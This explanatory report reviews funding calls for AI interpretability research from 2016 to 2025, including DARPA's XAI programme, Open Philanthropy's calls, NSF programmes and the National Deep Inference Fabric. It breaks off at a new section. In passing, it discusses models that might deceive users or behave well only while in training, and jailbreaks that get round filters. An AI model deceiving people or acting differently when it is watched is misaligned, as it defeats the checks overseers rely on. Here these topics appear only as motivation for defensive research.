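# Government and philanthropic funding calls for interpretability research

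## What a funding call is and what interpretability research costs

Interpretability is research that makes the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. Most current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers that a training process adjusts until the network does its task well. Developers design the training process but not the method the network ends up using, and in most cases they do not know what that method is. Governments and charities have offered researchers money to find out since 2016, beginning with a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Several British and American schemes followed in 2025 and 2026.

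A funding call is a funder's public invitation to apply for money to do a particular kind of work. The announced total is a poor guide to how much interpretability research will follow. Some of the money may go to other subjects, the funder may never pay some of it out, and much of what it does pay out goes to university buildings and administration.

### Interpretability and its mechanistic branch

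When a language model, a neural network that produces text, adds two numbers correctly, it may have memorised the sum from its training data or learned a way to add. Researchers can partly determine which it did, and how it adds if it learned to, with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. For example, they can test the model on sums it is unlikely to have seen and look at where it fails. White-box methods use the model's internals, meaning the numbers it stores and the intermediate values it computes. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that reverse-engineers these computations in a trained network.

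*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where researchers worked out how a network did its task. A small transformer, the design behind most language models, was trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. It learned a strategy that uses the Fourier transform, which recasts numbers as combinations of waves, whereas people might add and carry. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

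Mechanistic researchers study how a network solves a whole class of problems. Other interpretability researchers study why a trained network made one particular decision, for instance which parts of a photograph led to a label. Others build models that people can read from the start, such as small decision trees. Sharkey and colleagues count all of this as interpretability. Their test for understanding a network is demanding. Researchers must be able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling that behaviour. They say the field is still far from most of its goals and that writers use the word "mechanistic" inconsistently. The funding calls are at least as inconsistent, and some pay for methods that don't involve examining the inside of the model.

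### From recommendation to spending

A funded project often starts with a recommendation, in which a think tank or a government strategy urges somebody to fund interpretability. The recommendation commits no money, even if it names a sum. A government body may then publish a request for information (RFI) to ask companies and universities for facts or for an account of what they could do. Answering an RFI brings no funding either. Funding is first offered in a request for proposals (RFP), which sets out the work wanted, who may apply and how large the awards will be. The total in an RFP is announced money. Awarded money is what the funder promises to named projects after reviewers have read the applications. Spent money is what those projects have used, usually over several years. A charity can start with an RFP and skip the earlier stages.

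US federal money passes through more steps. Congress authorises a programme in one act and appropriates money for it in another. The agency then obligates the money, or commits it to particular recipients. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) notes that funds lapse if the agency does not obligate them within the specified period. The last step is the outlay, when cash reaches an account such as a grant recipient's.

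The amounts at these stages can differ widely. The Trump administration proposed cutting the 2026 budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for biomedical research, by 41%, but Congress kept it at about its earlier level. In July, three-quarters of the way through the fiscal year, the NIH had obligated only about half of the money, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). A former NIH official told the outlet that awards she had already signed were stopped after the health department, the White House or its budget office flagged them. Although the case is far removed from AI research, it is a reason for caution about any federal figure, because laboratories went without money that Congress had appropriated.

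Comparing figures from different stages is misleading. If two funders each announce $10 million, award $6 million, and have grantees who have spent $2 million after a year, comparing the first funder's announcement with the second's spending makes the first look five times as generous. Adding the stages together is worse, because the $2 million is part of the $6 million, which is part of the $10 million.

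### Grants, contracts, gifts and compute credits

In US federal practice, "grant" has a narrower meaning than in everyday use, where it covers almost any research money. Texas Tech University's *Award Definition Types* defines a grant as a transfer of money to a recipient for a public purpose, where the government is not buying something for its own use and the agency expects no substantial involvement in the work. If the sponsor is substantially involved, the award is a cooperative agreement, which the University of Maryland's *Characteristics of Sponsored Project Award Types* (2024) lists separately from gifts, grants and contracts.

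A contract is a purchase of a promised result. The University of Maine's *Basics of Federal Contracting* warns that failure to deliver that result on time and on budget could bring criminal, civil or financial consequences for the university. Nobody can promise results in a young science, so a team contracted to deliver a working tool may be in breach if its method fails, while a team on a grant can report the failure and move on.

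A gift requires the least in return. *Gift or Grant*, guidance from the Medical University of South Carolina, associates gifts with the absence of any quid pro quo, while required audits, detailed financial reports or a right to revoke the money point to a grant or contract. A scheme's name does not determine which kind of award a researcher gets. Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024, issues requests for proposals and expects project budgets, yet Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) refers to "gift letters" for its awards. If the recipient is a university outside the United States, the funder must also establish that the university is equivalent to an American public charity. Schmidt Sciences pays for this check.

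Compute credits are an allowance of processing power from a particular provider, which a team can use to train, run or study models but not to pay salaries. Their face value may also follow the provider's price list, which can be well above what the processing time costs the provider. A total that adds credits to cash therefore overstates what a team can freely spend.

### Counting the interpretability share

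Many calls cover AI safety as a whole and divide it by purpose rather than method. A Schmidt Sciences call is typical. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI*, a notice for the university's own staff, lists the call's aims: to characterise and forecast misalignment (AI systems pursuing ends their developers did not intend), to develop measurements and interventions that generalise, and to oversee systems with superhuman capabilities and address the risks of many AI agents interacting. An interpretability project could fit any of these aims, but so could a project that never examines a model's internals. Unless the funder labels its awards by method, readers cannot tell how much of the call's total goes to interpretability.

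The following sections count a project as interpretability only if its published description gives understanding the model as a main aim. For example, a project to find out how a model represents deception counts, but a project to build an alarm for deceptive answers does not. This holds even if the alarm reads the model's internal values, unless explaining those values is also a stated aim. The rule tends to undercount, and it depends on short public summaries that applicants may have written for other readers, but anyone can check the counts against the funder's own list.

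### What the money buys

Salaries are the largest item in the example below. Postdocs, researchers in the first years after a doctorate, do much of the research at universities. MIT's *Postdoc Basics* (2026) explains that the university usually charges a postdoctoral associate's salary, plus a percentage for benefits, to a grant or contract that the supervising professor has won.

A grant that funds a doctoral student pays a stipend and at least part of the tuition. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's *FY27 Proposal Budget Resources* (2026) lists an engineering PhD student at $50,588 a year before overhead, compared with $71,233 for a postdoc. Of the student's cost, $30,000 is stipend and most of the rest is tuition. Richer universities pay some of the tuition themselves. MIT covers 55% of it for research assistants on sponsored research, so the grant pays 45% (*Research Assistant Tuition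 Subsidy FAQ*, 2026). Stanford (2026) found that the cost of a research assistant on its sponsored projects rose about 45% between 2016 and 2026.

Interpretability research needs substantial compute because the analysis itself can involve training a network. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot simply label them one by one. A common remedy is sparse dictionary learning, in which researchers train a second, simpler network on the first network's internal values to separate these things. Some calls provide for this need, and *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* invited applicants to request computing resources along with a budget of $300,000 to $1 million. Teams also need software that records and alters a model's internal values while it runs, and engineers to maintain that software. If a developer has published the model's files,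 access to the internals costs nothing extra as long as the team has hardware large enough to run the model.

Overhead, which universities call indirect or "facilities and administrative" cost, covers shared expenses that can't be assigned to a single project. Stanford's *Rates* (2021) lists depreciation of buildings and equipment, utilities, maintenance, general administration, student services and the library. American universities negotiate an overhead rate with the federal government and charge it as a percentage of a project's eligible direct costs. Stanford's rate for on-campus research was 54% in fiscal year 2026.

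### What $1 million buys over two years

Suppose a team at MIT wins a two-year federal grant of $1 million and spends all of it on postdocs. Waitz (2025), in *Minimum salary/stipend for postdocs*, set the lowest permitted salary at $73,308 from July 2026. Benefits add 27.2%, according to MIT's *FY27 Provisional Employee Benefit (EB) and Vacation Accrual (VA) Rates*. Overhead then adds 62% to the sum of the two, the provisional figure for fiscal year 2027 in MIT's *Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates*. One researcher-year, meaning one person at work full-time for a year, therefore costs

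73,308 × 1.272 × 1.62 ≈ $151,000,

and the million buys about 6.6 of them. At $90,000, the top of the range in MIT's *Postdoctoral Salary and Health Insurance Rates*, it buys 5.4. The sum leaves out pay rises in the second year, any share of the professor's salary, and a 9.9% charge for vacation that would lower the first figure to about 6.1 if it applied to postdocs.

A million dollars from a charity pays for more research because less of it goes to overhead. Under the policy in Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs*, an award covers no overhead unless the agreement expressly allows it, and then at most 10% of the total award. MIT's 62% rate is a share of direct costs, which works out to about 38% of the total award.

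| Overhead terms | Left for direct costs | Postdoc-years at $73,308 | Postdoc-years at $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's federal rate, 62% of direct costs | $617,000 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Schmidt Sciences' maximum, 10% of the award | $900,000 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| No overhead | $1,000,000 | 10.7 | 8.7 |

Interpretability teams have expenses besides salaries, and the difference in overhead most affects the money left for them. Three postdocs at the minimum salary for two years would cost $906,000 of the federal grant. The remaining $94,000 could all go toward a server, because MIT charges no overhead on equipment, but it would cover only about $58,000 of rented computing time if the rental carried the usual 62% overhead. Under the Schmidt Sciences limit, the same three postdocs would leave about $340,000. Location also affects how much research a grant can fund. At UAB's cost of a postdoc, $1 million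 on the Schmidt Sciences terms would pay for 12.6 researcher-years.

When a grant pays low overhead, someone else has to cover the rest of the cost of running the buildings. At Stanford, the laboratory bears some of that cost through tuition. From the 2026–27 academic year, the university pays 75% of a research assistant's tuition on grants that carry full overhead and 40% on other grants. Stanford says the rise from 55% to 75% saves a laboratory about $8,500 a year for a typical assistant, which implies full tuition of around $42,500. The laboratory would then pay about $10,600 a year per assistant on grants with full overhead and $25,500 on other grants.

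According to RAND's *Modelling changes to UKRI's Full Economic Costing policy* (2026), Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), has generally paid 80% of a project's full economic cost, including overhead, since 2002. A £1 million award therefore supports £1.25 million of research, and the university covers the remaining £250,000. RAND's analysts think a lower rate might deter smaller universities from applying but change little for the leading ones, though they call their findings exploratory. If they are right, a charity that pays little overhead gets more research per dollar but may also unintentionally limit its applicants to institutions that can cover the rest.

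American overhead rates may not last. The administration tried to cap what the NIH pays for overhead, but an appeals court found that the cap violated a provision in Congress's spending laws, the American Institute of Physics reported. The administration then dropped its challenge to the ruling, and R&D World reported that budget laws barred agencies from changing overhead payments until 30 September 2026. University associations are promoting a replacement model. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, describes both funding levels and protective wording as unsettled, with stopgap funding due to expire on 11 December.

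None of these budgets includes access to the internals of a closed frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A company can record any internal value of its own models, compare versions saved at different points in training, and run large experiments on hardware it already has. Outside groups usually reach the same models through an interface that returns only outputs, which rules out white-box methods. They work instead on models whose files are public and hope that the findings carry over. A funder can pay for a bigger computer, but access to a closed model requires the company's consent, which may limit some projects more than money does.

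## The first programmes, 2016 to 2024

DARPA published the first of these calls, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016. The agency was thinking of military staff who would have to act on a machine's advice. One of its examples, which Nextgov quoted in *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016), was an intelligence analyst whose software recommends what to investigate next. DARPA argued that the analyst needs to understand why the software made the recommendation, and that people won't make full use of AI until they trust it.

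### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA set a deadline of 1 November 2016 for full proposals for a four-year programme that would start in May 2017, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA artificial intelligence project aims to help humans and machines get along* (2016). DARPA expected to hire several contractors, at least one of them with expertise in the psychology of explanation.

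That requirement followed from how DARPA divided the work. The day after the call came out, David Gunning presented the programme to applicants and described two technical areas in his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). Teams in one area would build explainable learning systems, each combining a model with an interface that presented its explanations. A team in the other would develop a psychological model of what a good explanation is.

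DARPA also set the teams two kinds of problem: classifying events of interest in a mixture of media, and constructing decision policies for an autonomous system on simulated missions. The forum post *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI* reproduces the passages of the call that describe them. An analyst sorting video and a soldier supervising a drone would be natural users of the results.

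DARPA planned to test the explanations on people. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), it told applicants that the user would be an expert in the subject matter but not in machine learning, and that it would recruit test subjects of average expertise for the second phase. Explanations had to let the user interact with the system and ask for more detail, and had to convey the system's uncertainty. By November 2017, Gunning had reduced the user's needs to six questions, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?"

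Trust was harder to specify. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, by Gunning and Aha, described systems that users could "appropriately" trust. The qualifier matters because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer makes the user worse off. Asking people only how much they trusted the system would give such an explanation a high score. A better experiment would measure whether they accept the system's good advice and reject its bad advice.

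The programme ended in 2021. DARPA had planned for it to produce a library of machine-learning and user-interface software modules that military or commercial developers could refine later. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, the retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, defines the goal entirely as helping end users better understand, trust and manage AI systems. Researchers who wanted to study what a network computes, regardless of whether an analyst could use the answer, needed a different funder.

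### Explaining an output and reverse-engineering a network

The difference between these two aims is easiest to see in an image classifier. Suppose a network labels a photograph "car" and a user wants to know why. One black-box method, using only the network's inputs and outputs, is to cover one region of the photograph at a time with a grey patch and record how far the score for "car" falls. If it falls most when the patch covers the wheels, the software can highlight the wheels as an explanation for the user.

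The highlighted wheels explain only one label on one photograph. The network might also label empty roads "car" for reasons unrelated to wheels, and nobody would know until someone tested it on an empty road.

A mechanistic researcher starts from the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that researchers have studied closely, one neuron detects wheels and feeds into another that detects cars. The parameters linking the two are positive only at the bottom of the car detector's field of view, because cars have their wheels at the bottom. This claim applies to every image the network will process. Researchers can test it by moving the positive values to the top, which should make the car detector start to favour upside-down cars. But the claim covers one connection in a network with millions of parameters, and it would be of little use to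 an analyst who has to make a decision quickly.

The two kinds of work therefore need different tests. DARPA's evaluation with users can show that an explanation helps people, but not that it describes the network accurately. Reverse-engineering can produce an accurate description that helps nobody. The next funder cared about correctness and said almost nothing about users.

### Open Philanthropy's call of 2021

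In October 2021, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, invited proposals for work on AI alignment. In their introduction to the call, Beckstead and Bergal defined alignment as building AI systems that are more capable than their designers and robustly try to do what the designers intended. Anyone could apply by the deadline of 10 January 2022, including people in industry and people with no institution. Applicants could normally request up to $1 million over at most two years. Grantees had to send Open Philanthropy a three-page progress report every six months.

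Interpretability was one of four research directions. The others were measuring and forecasting risks, improving the human feedback that developers use to train models, and making models truthful and honest. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, wrote the interpretability section, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted as *Interpretability*.

Olah divided safety problems into known and unknown ones. Developers can test for a failure they anticipate and train it away, but testing helps much less with failures nobody thought of. A model might also behave well throughout training and badly in a situation that training did not cover. In the extreme case, it might do so deliberately, because it can tell when it is in training. Programmers face a milder version of this problem in ordinary software and deal with it partly by reading the code, but nobody can read a neural network that way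 by default. Olah compared a network's parameters to a program's assembly instructions, the low-level commands that a processor executes, and proposed translating them back into something an auditor could review.

Olah's evidence that this might work came from small cases. Researchers had looked inside CLIP, a model that connects images with text, and found neurons related to pregnancy, parental status, mental health and religion, as well as the race and gender categories that bias studies usually cover. One neuron for Asian culture raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". Olah presented this as a proof of concept that reverse-engineering can surface concerns nobody anticipated. It is a modest proof of concept, because a tester with a longer list of attributes might have found the same associations from the model's outputs.

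He set six criteria for projects:

- They should map a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand.
- Rigorous understanding of a narrow part of a model is better than loose understanding of the whole.
- Methods must be able to discover algorithms that nobody expected, without assuming in advance what the network computes.
- Methods should work on standard, widely used networks.
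- There should be a plausible path from the method to a full mechanistic understanding.
- With enough human effort the method should plausibly scale to that full understanding, so the work must not grow exponentially with the size of the model.

Most of what DARPA had wanted would fail the first of these criteria. The third also rules out probing, a popular white-box technique in which researchers choose a concept, such as the grammatical subject of a sentence, and train a small classifier to detect it in the model's internal values. Probing fails this criterion because it can only find what the researchers thought to look for. The last two criteria differ in that reviewers can judge whether a path to full understanding is plausible, but in 2021 they had no finished example to compare it with.

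Olah acknowledged that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. Researchers had reverse-engineered about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, the closest case. The largest circuit (a group of connected neurons that together carry out some computation) they had reverse-engineered had about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a language model. He proposed three tests for whether researchers fully understood a network. They could have a theory of every neuron and prove it layer by layer, taking the previous layer's theory as given. They could account for every parameter. Or they could reproduce the network by writing its parameters by hand, without looking at the original. Researchers had roughly managed all three for the circuits that detect curves.

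The call emphasised scaling up from there. One hope was to find regularities that shrink the task. Researchers had already done this in the early layers of image classifiers, where many neurons are rotated copies of one another and accounting for such symmetries can simplify a circuit by as much as 50 times. Another hope was to isolate the part of a model that matters for safety. Olah imagined researchers finding that 0.1% of a language model's neurons handle social reasoning, so that auditors would know where to look for deception.

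Besides scale, the main obstacle was that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. An auditor who finds a "female" neuron that excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron will call it bias, but it is much less clear what to conclude when a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron.

Not everyone thought scale should come first. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who noted that he hadn't worked on interpretability, commented under the post that he was very excited about studying small parts of models without worrying too much about scalability, and thought this could provide compelling warnings about future risks. The two views lead to different grants. Understanding one circuit that does something alarming is enough for a warning, but understanding a circuit of 50,000 parameters does little to establish that a model is safe until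 someone shows how to understand the rest of the model.

On safety, Olah wanted to know what determines whether a language model produces true or false statements, and whether a model is deceiving its users. He suggested a weaker and a stronger version of the second question. In the weaker version, the model produces a statement that it internally represents as false. In the stronger version, it also represents another participant in the conversation, whom it aims to persuade of the falsehood. Both are hard to distinguish from an honest mistake using outputs alone, which makes deception one of the better arguments for studying a model's internals. However, none of the six criteria required a project to show that it could catch a fault that a simpler method would miss.

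### What the 2021 call paid for

Open Philanthropy first reported awards of $14,459,002, dated April 2022, in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. It later raised the figure, which has been $15,700,072 since an update in March 2024. Both totals cover all four directions, and Open Philanthropy does not break them down by direction.

The names allow a rough estimate. The updated page lists 23 recipients, five of them under interpretability: David Bau at Northeastern University, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Ruth Fong at Princeton, Surya Ganguli at Stanford and Roger Grosse at Toronto. If every recipient had received the same amount, interpretability's part would be

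15.7 × 5/23 ≈ $3.4 million.

The true figure could be well above or below that. The names in the list follow the word "include", so it may be incomplete. The 2022 version also has two names in the interpretability group, listed without institutions, that are missing from the later one. Seven grants at the normal maximum would still total only $7 million.

At least one of the grants led to further funding. Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern another $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on interpreting large language models, which it described as a follow-on to its 2022 support. Bau later led the largest interpretability award that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) made in this period, among the programmes described here. It is unclear whether he would have done so without Open Philanthropy's money, but the early grants went to someone who later built something other researchers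 could use.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF is the US government agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities. In February 2023 it published *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a funding call run with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a private foundation. The announced total was $20 million, split evenly between two fiscal years. Only American universities and non-profit research organisations could apply, which excluded the independent researchers and companies that Open Philanthropy had welcomed.

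Applicants could request up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four years. In each round, NSF would make up to five of the smaller awards and up to four of the larger ones, which at their maximum sizes would use all of the $10 million available. Open Philanthropy reports granting NSF $5 million to pass on to researchers through the programme. That grant is presumably part of the $20 million and, if so, adding Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants to NSF's programme totals would count it twice.

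NSF devoted one sentence of the programme's summary to interpretability and repeated it in the introduction. After several sentences about robustness and monitoring, NSF wrote that safety may "in some instances" require new methods for reverse-engineering and interpreting the internal logic of learned models, to find unexpected behaviour that black-box testing could not. The reasoning is close to Olah's, but the requirements for applicants differed. Every proposal had to define safety precisely for a whole system, state the assumptions about its environment under which that safety would hold, and include a plan to validate the result by simulation, prototyping and work with an actual system. NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked a required part.

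A team working on a self-driving car can meet those terms. It can define safety as keeping a certain distance from pedestrians, state the weather and road conditions it assumes, and run the car. A team that wants to know how a language model stores facts has no comparable definition. NSF did not exclude language models, and its description of eligible systems covered general-purpose ones that others adapt to many uses. But according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants at the programme's February 2025 workshop recognised that safety is less well defined for chatbots than for robots and depends more on context.

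NSF announced the first round in 2023, awarding $10.9 million to eleven projects, slightly more money and more projects than it had planned. Consistent with the call's terms, most of the projects concern robots, vehicles, power grids or the reinforcement learning that controls such machines. Two deal with generative AI: a Harvard project on theoretical assurances that systems will not stray from their intended behaviour, and a project at UCLA and the University of Illinois on verifying safety constraints. None of the eleven published summaries gives understanding a model's internals as an aim, though the full proposals may include some interpretability work.

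According to the workshop report, most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, formal methods (the mathematical verification of software) or the study of computer-controlled physical systems. The organisers invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models to widen the discussion, but the report does not include interpretability among the four research communities that AI safety should bring together. It lists interpretability under research questions, as a possible way to help defend language models against attack. The programme mainly left behind a group of engineers who work on safety guarantees for autonomous machines. NSF has since archived the call.

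### The National Deep Inference Fabric

NSF's other investment addressed the difficulty of running very large language models. By 2024 some developers had published the files of such models, so anyone could in principle examine them, but few university laboratories could run one. The largest model that NSF's project now offers, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a common storage format, they take up 810 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, a processor made for AI work, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a laboratory would need six of them just to hold the model.

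Researchers could not study a model's internals by renting access from a company, because commercial services return only outputs. NSF described a platform that reveals the internal computations of cutting-edge language models as "a capability currently unavailable in academia". In 2024 it announced $9 million for Northeastern University to build one, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), with Bau as principal investigator. "Inference" here means running a trained model.

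NSF announced the award as a grant, but the federal award record, reproduced in HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, lists it as a cooperative agreement, which means NSF expects to be substantially involved in the work. According to the record, the work runs from May 2024 to April 2028. NSF initially obligated $1,609,400 and had obligated a total of $6,191,643 by August 2025, about 69% of the announced sum.

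The service relies mainly on software. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes NNsight, a program that extends PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, with "deferred remote execution". The researcher writes instructions for an experiment on an ordinary computer, NNsight records them without running them, and NDIF runs them on a copy of the model already in its memory.

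Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model works out which country a question is about. The experiment might go like this:

1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "The capital of Japan is" and asks NNsight to save the internal values at the last word of the prompt, at layer 40.
2. In a second run the prompt is "The capital of Kenya is", with an instruction to overwrite the values at the same word and layer with the saved ones.
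3. NNsight turns the instructions into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF runs the model, makes the substitution when the computation reaches layer 40, and sends back the results that the researcher asked for.

If the model now answers "Tokyo", the values at that point carry the information that decides the answer. If it still answers "Nairobi", either the information takes another path or the model has not yet assembled it by layer 40. The researcher repeats the experiment at other layers to find out which. The experiment requires changing a value in the middle of the computation, so a service that only returned text could not support it.

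Sharing a model among many users makes it affordable to run. On an ordinary research supercomputer, each user reserves processors and loads a private copy of the model, which is wasteful when the experiment takes a fraction of a second. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, many users can send such short tasks to one loaded copy at the same time. They can also develop a method on a small model on their own machines and then run the same code remotely on a large one.

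The service is now running and is free for researchers. Users need an American affiliation or collaborator, although anyone can install NNsight on their own hardware. A web application called Workbench lets people run experiments without writing code. The service runs on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer in NSF's own portfolio, so the $9 million probably understates its cost to the public. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists an image generator and three language models, and NDIF offers to load others on request, including versions saved partway through training. NDIF claims more than 100 universities and laboratories and over 1,000 research citations. These figures measure use, not how much of the research would have happened anyway on smaller models.

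NDIF is limited to models whose files are public. Bau promised access to "the largest open AI models", a narrower category than the "cutting-edge" models in NSF's announcement. One such open model, Llama-3.1-405B, came out in July 2024. Researchers never handle the files, so a willing company could run the same kind of service on a closed model and let outsiders record and alter its internal values.

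### What the programmes shared and what they left unfunded

The funders' own pages give amounts for the three later programmes, and interpretability's place in each is very different.

| Programme | Awarded | Interpretability in it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 call | $15.7 million | 5 of 23 named recipients, with no amount given |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round | $10.9 million | None of 11 project summaries |
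| National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million | The purpose of the whole award |

Computing infrastructure therefore probably received more money than all the interpretability projects from Open Philanthropy's call combined. In all four programmes, including DARPA's, universities and research contractors did the work outside the companies building the most capable models. The funders mostly treated interpretability as a means to other goals, such as user trust or system safety.

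The funders disagreed about what would count as success. DARPA wanted explanations that helped a user, Open Philanthropy wanted a correct account of the network, and NSF wanted evidence that a whole system met its safety specification. But a developer deciding whether to adopt a mechanistic method needs to know whether it finds faults that cheaper tests miss, which requires running both on the same models. None of the funders made that comparison a condition of its interpretability funding. Such a condition would arguably have been premature in 2021, when the largest circuit anyone understood had 50,000 parameters, but by 2024 that justification was becoming less convincing.

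Access to closed models was the other large gap. Open Philanthropy offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models, but OpenAI only let customers query and fine-tune them, not see their internal values. NDIF opened up large public models but not closed ones.

Independent researchers also had fewer places to apply for funding after Open Philanthropy's call closed in January 2022. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was not open to them or to companies. NDIF offers independent researchers computing time if they have an American collaborator, but no salary. Open Philanthropy's grants were for single projects and not renewable, though it said it might invite the best grantees to apply for larger ones. Open Philanthropy did not issue another call that gave interpretability similar prominence until 2025.

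## The case for more money and Open Philanthropy's call, 2025

When Open Philanthropy opened its next call in early 2025, supporters of interpretability were making a more urgent case than Olah had made in 2021. They argued that AI models were improving so quickly that researchers might not learn to understand them in time. Dario Amodei added dates to this argument in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which he founded with Olah and others.

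### Amodei's race between understanding and capability

Amodei traces several problems to developers' inability to see how their models work. The most serious is deception. He writes that watching how a model behaves in tests is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because the answer is useful but unreliable. Another problem is misuse. Developers filter models to stop them from helping with weapons, but users get round the filters with "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, and Amodei hopes that seeing inside models would let them block jailbreaks systematically. He adds that some laws, such as those on mortgage lending, require an explanation of each decision, which rules out opaque models.

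Suspected deception is a stronger reason to fund interpretability than lenders' need for explanations, because a lender can use a simpler model, while a developer who suspects deception has fewer alternatives. However, Amodei conceded in 2025 that, outside somewhat artificial experiments, nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power. He thought interpretability was the most likely way to find such evidence if it existed.

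His optimism came from recent work at Anthropic, where researchers had used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a combination of neurons that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the researchers had found about 3% at most. They had also traced a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expects a model to contain millions. In one circuit, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

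Amodei admits that a list of features and circuits doesn't make a model safer. To try out a practical use, Anthropic had one team train a flaw into a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei doesn't compare the teams that used the tools with those that didn't, so the exercise is weak evidence that the tools made the difference.

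Amodei would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), interpretability will become an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. But he thinks AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is a lower standard than the one in his bet.

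A simple calculation shows the size of the gap. If interpretability progressed at a steady rate, the speed-up it needed would be

years until interpretability matures ÷ years until powerful AI arrives.

By Amodei's figures, powerful AI was one to two years away when he wrote, so the speed-up is between 2.5 times (5 ÷ 2) and 10 times (10 ÷ 1). These numbers are rough because research rarely progresses at a steady rate, but even the lower one would mean more than doubling the pace of a whole field almost at once.

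Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and warned them that Anthropic intended to use it to win customers. He also wanted many more academics and independent researchers to join the field, since much of the work doesn't require huge amounts of compute. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model, but thought it too early to require any particular test. He also wanted the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. If democracies were a year or two ahead, they could use part of that lead to wait for interpretability to catch up.

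If powerful AI came two years later, the necessary speed-up would fall to between 1.25 and 3.3, a reduction that a grant programme probably could not match. But Amodei is sceptical that companies would wait, given how much money AI can make. His list does not include public research funding.

### Whether public money would narrow the gap

Others concluded that governments should pay for the research, even though companies already spend far more on AI than any government would. When the US government requested information for a national AI plan, the Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), a Washington think tank for innovation policy, argued that the kind of research matters as well as the amount. Companies concentrate on commercial applications and do less on interpretability, robustness and security. Governments have corrected this sort of imbalance before, for example by investing in solar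 power for decades.

Private investors have also funded interpretability. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, with Anthropic among the investors (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). It later raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). These investors bought shares in a business, and some of their money will go to products and sales. Still, the argument that nobody will pay for interpretability unless the government does is too strong. Public money probably adds most where the results are hard to sell, such as a test that all researchers can use or a demonstration that a popular method fails.

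Timing is a bigger problem for the race argument. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) that fundamental research in any field often takes many years or even decades to produce usable techniques, but thought there might be enough time anyway. If Amodei's dates are right, a two-year grant awarded in 2025 would end around the time its results were most needed, and other people would then have to turn them into working tools.

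Amodei answers that even late or partial progress is worth having, because each advance makes it somewhat easier to find faults in a model. That seems right, but it changes the argument for funding. If more money can't close the gap, the reason to provide it has to be that an extra million dollars finds or prevents more faults when spent on interpretability than on other safety work. The two dates alone aren't enough to establish this.

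Interpretability may also make AI more capable. Open Philanthropy suggested several projects to applicants, including one to improve a model's performance by finding and removing the parts of its parameters that are only "noise". IFP counted faster military adoption of AI as a benefit of making models more reliable. These may be good reasons to fund the research, but a funder whose main worry is that capabilities are moving too fast would need to favour work that makes models easier to check over work that makes them more capable.

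### The proposals to the US government

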